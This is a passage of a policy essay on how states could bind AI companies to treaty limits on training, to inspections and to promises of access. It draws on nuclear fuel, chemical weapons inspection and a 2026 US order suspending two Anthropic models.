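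The commission then stopped taking long-term orders and left the next plants to private industry. No company had firmly committed to building one, and two of the three companies that had been studying a $3 billion plant together had withdrawn.

Nixon promised that the United States would fulfil the conditional contracts whatever happened, but he resigned three days later. Brazil's government denounced the United States as unreliable, and in 1975 it agreed to buy up to eight West German reactors along with enrichment technology. Patti and Spektor show that Brazil's talks with West Germany had begun in February 1974, so the American decision strengthened Brazil's search for another supplier but did not start it. The GAO warned that the United States could lose the influence it had over other countries' nuclear policies as the main supplier. According to a 1979 memo in the files of the US Nuclear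 Regulatory Commission (NRC), the United States had taken no new orders for five years and was struggling to keep foreign customers.

A country that relied on another's AI could face the same problem if chips ran short. Somebody would have to choose between customers at home, allies and countries promised access by treaty, no matter who owned the data centres.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

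The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for sending international inspectors into private companies. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that plants making ordinary products are not also making weapons. In 2015 the OPCW was carrying out 241 industry inspections a year, and over 80 states had plants that it could inspect, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025. China had received 429 OPCW inspections by the end of 2015, 100 of them related to weapons that Japan had abandoned there, according to its own implementation report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*.

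Only governments sign the convention, and each passes its duties on to companies by law. Britain did this through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, after consultations with industry that guidance from its energy department, DESNZ, describes as intensive. British companies, universities and public bodies give information to the government, which must send the OPCW a declaration within 90 days of the end of each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. An Australian law (Australian Government, 1994) makes it an offence to produce listed chemicals without a permit or to interfere with monitoring equipment. It also provides for "managed access", which lets a site protect confidential information during inspections.

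AI companies would need more protection than chemical companies, because a thief could copy a model's weights in full. Inspectors who only needed to know how much a group of chips had been running would not have to see the weights. The bigger difference is that a cap on training would restrict the main business of a frontier AI company, whereas the chemical convention left most companies' products alone, since few of them wanted to make nerve gas.

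### What a government would need

| Promise to other states | Power needed over companies | American position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a limit | Refuse or halt a training run | No federal licensing law |
| International inspections | Admit inspectors and punish obstruction | A draft bill would put government evaluators in companies |
| Access for other countries | Compel companies to provide it, or buy it | Officials have blocked access and promote exports |

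A government would also have to settle with the owners. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, though a rule that only restricts how owners use it often requires none. A ban on training would probably lead to years of lawsuits over whether it took property or only restricted its use. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Compensation for a training ban should be well below the full value of the data centres, because they could still run existing models.

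Access depends mostly on money. The United States has a programme to promote AI exports, but Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A promise to poorer countries would instead require the government to pay for services that no company would find profitable.

### The export order of June 2026

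On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, which Just Security pointed out would have needed a legal basis. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

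Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's directive the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

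The order's legal basis was uncertain because using a model over the internet may not count as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a customer who types a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Officials could argue that answers reveal the technology, since a rival can train its own model on millions of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The same rules do not treat releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

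Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Aware of the standoff, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a framework backed by such a threat is voluntary in name only.

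The episode shows that a government can control a model it does not own, at least for a few weeks. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training more. It also gave other countries a reason to doubt any American promise of access. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) concluded much as Brazil's government had in 1974 that a country needs its own technology. By October the administration had still not published its framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments.

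### European powers and American bills

The European Union has a clearer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers depend on a company wanting European customers, and an American developer could give up those customers and continue training. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing.

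By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what a treaty would need because it would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

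Any such law would also have to survive in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing law in case they do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal rules for models whose weights anyone can download. A treaty that required such rules could therefore fail in an American court after the president had signed it.

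### States alone as parties

In the most familiar design, only states sign the treaty, and they pass laws that bind their companies, as they do for chemicals. A company would still have to obey the law if it changed owners or no longer wanted to comply. Belfield thinks governments could enforce such laws by letting only companies that accept oversight collect large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to respond in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run.

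The disadvantage is that the treaty would be only as strong as each country's laws. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national standards to work less well when countries are racing one another, because each has a reason to be lenient with its own developers. International inspections would reduce this problem, as they do for chemicals, but governments would first have to pass laws that let inspectors in.

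### Companies as additional signatories

Companies could also sign commitments, either alongside the treaty or in contracts under it. They know their systems better than officials do, and a contract could specify how much computing power a country would receive and at what price. The 1974 shortage offers some support for this approach. Mexico had bought two American reactors through the IAEA, under supply agreements signed by the United States, Mexico and the agency. Because of those agreements, the Atomic Energy Commission gave Mexico firm fuel contracts, when following the order of requests would have given it only conditional ones.

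In that case, though, the supplier was a government agency. A private company's signature would not have protected foreign customers from the export order of June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised them. The American government would also have to sign and agree not to block the service except on stated grounds. Company signatures are also a weak way to restrain training. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think self-governance by companies fails when the rewards for taking risks outweigh the disapproval of others, and a company that refused to sign could overtake those that did. Companies that signed might also demand a say in the rules that limit them.

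### Public ownership or partnership

If governments owned frontier AI, they could stop training it without suing anyone. In 1946, before the NPT, the American government's Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a similar approach to nuclear technology, in which an international authority would own uranium mines and all plants capable of making bomb material (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). The Baruch Plan kept much of this proposal. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly on advanced AI would need less intrusive monitoring than separate national projects, though countries might lose some sovereignty.

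Belfield suggests a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, expand, and absorb the remaining private projects before its members sought agreements with adversaries. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large companies or to one country. But the partnership might already have a long lead by the time it negotiated with China, and the Baruch Plan failed over that kind of advantage. The partnership would also be expensive, since Belfield expects frontier training to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

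Shared ownership also fails if the host country takes over the plant. In the 1970s the United States proposed that Iran reprocess nuclear fuel in a plant run jointly with foreign partners. Henry Kissinger supported such plants in public but privately called the idea a "fraud". He pointed out that Iran could expel its partners, who might not protest for fear of losing other business there. A shared AI data centre in the United States would pose the same risk to every other member.

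Laws that bind companies are therefore the best basis for limits on training, because governments have used them for decades and can pass them without buying the companies. Promises of access need both laws and supply contracts, with the supplier's government as a party to the contracts. Public ownership makes most sense for systems too dangerous for any company to sell, since their owners would lose the least by giving them up.
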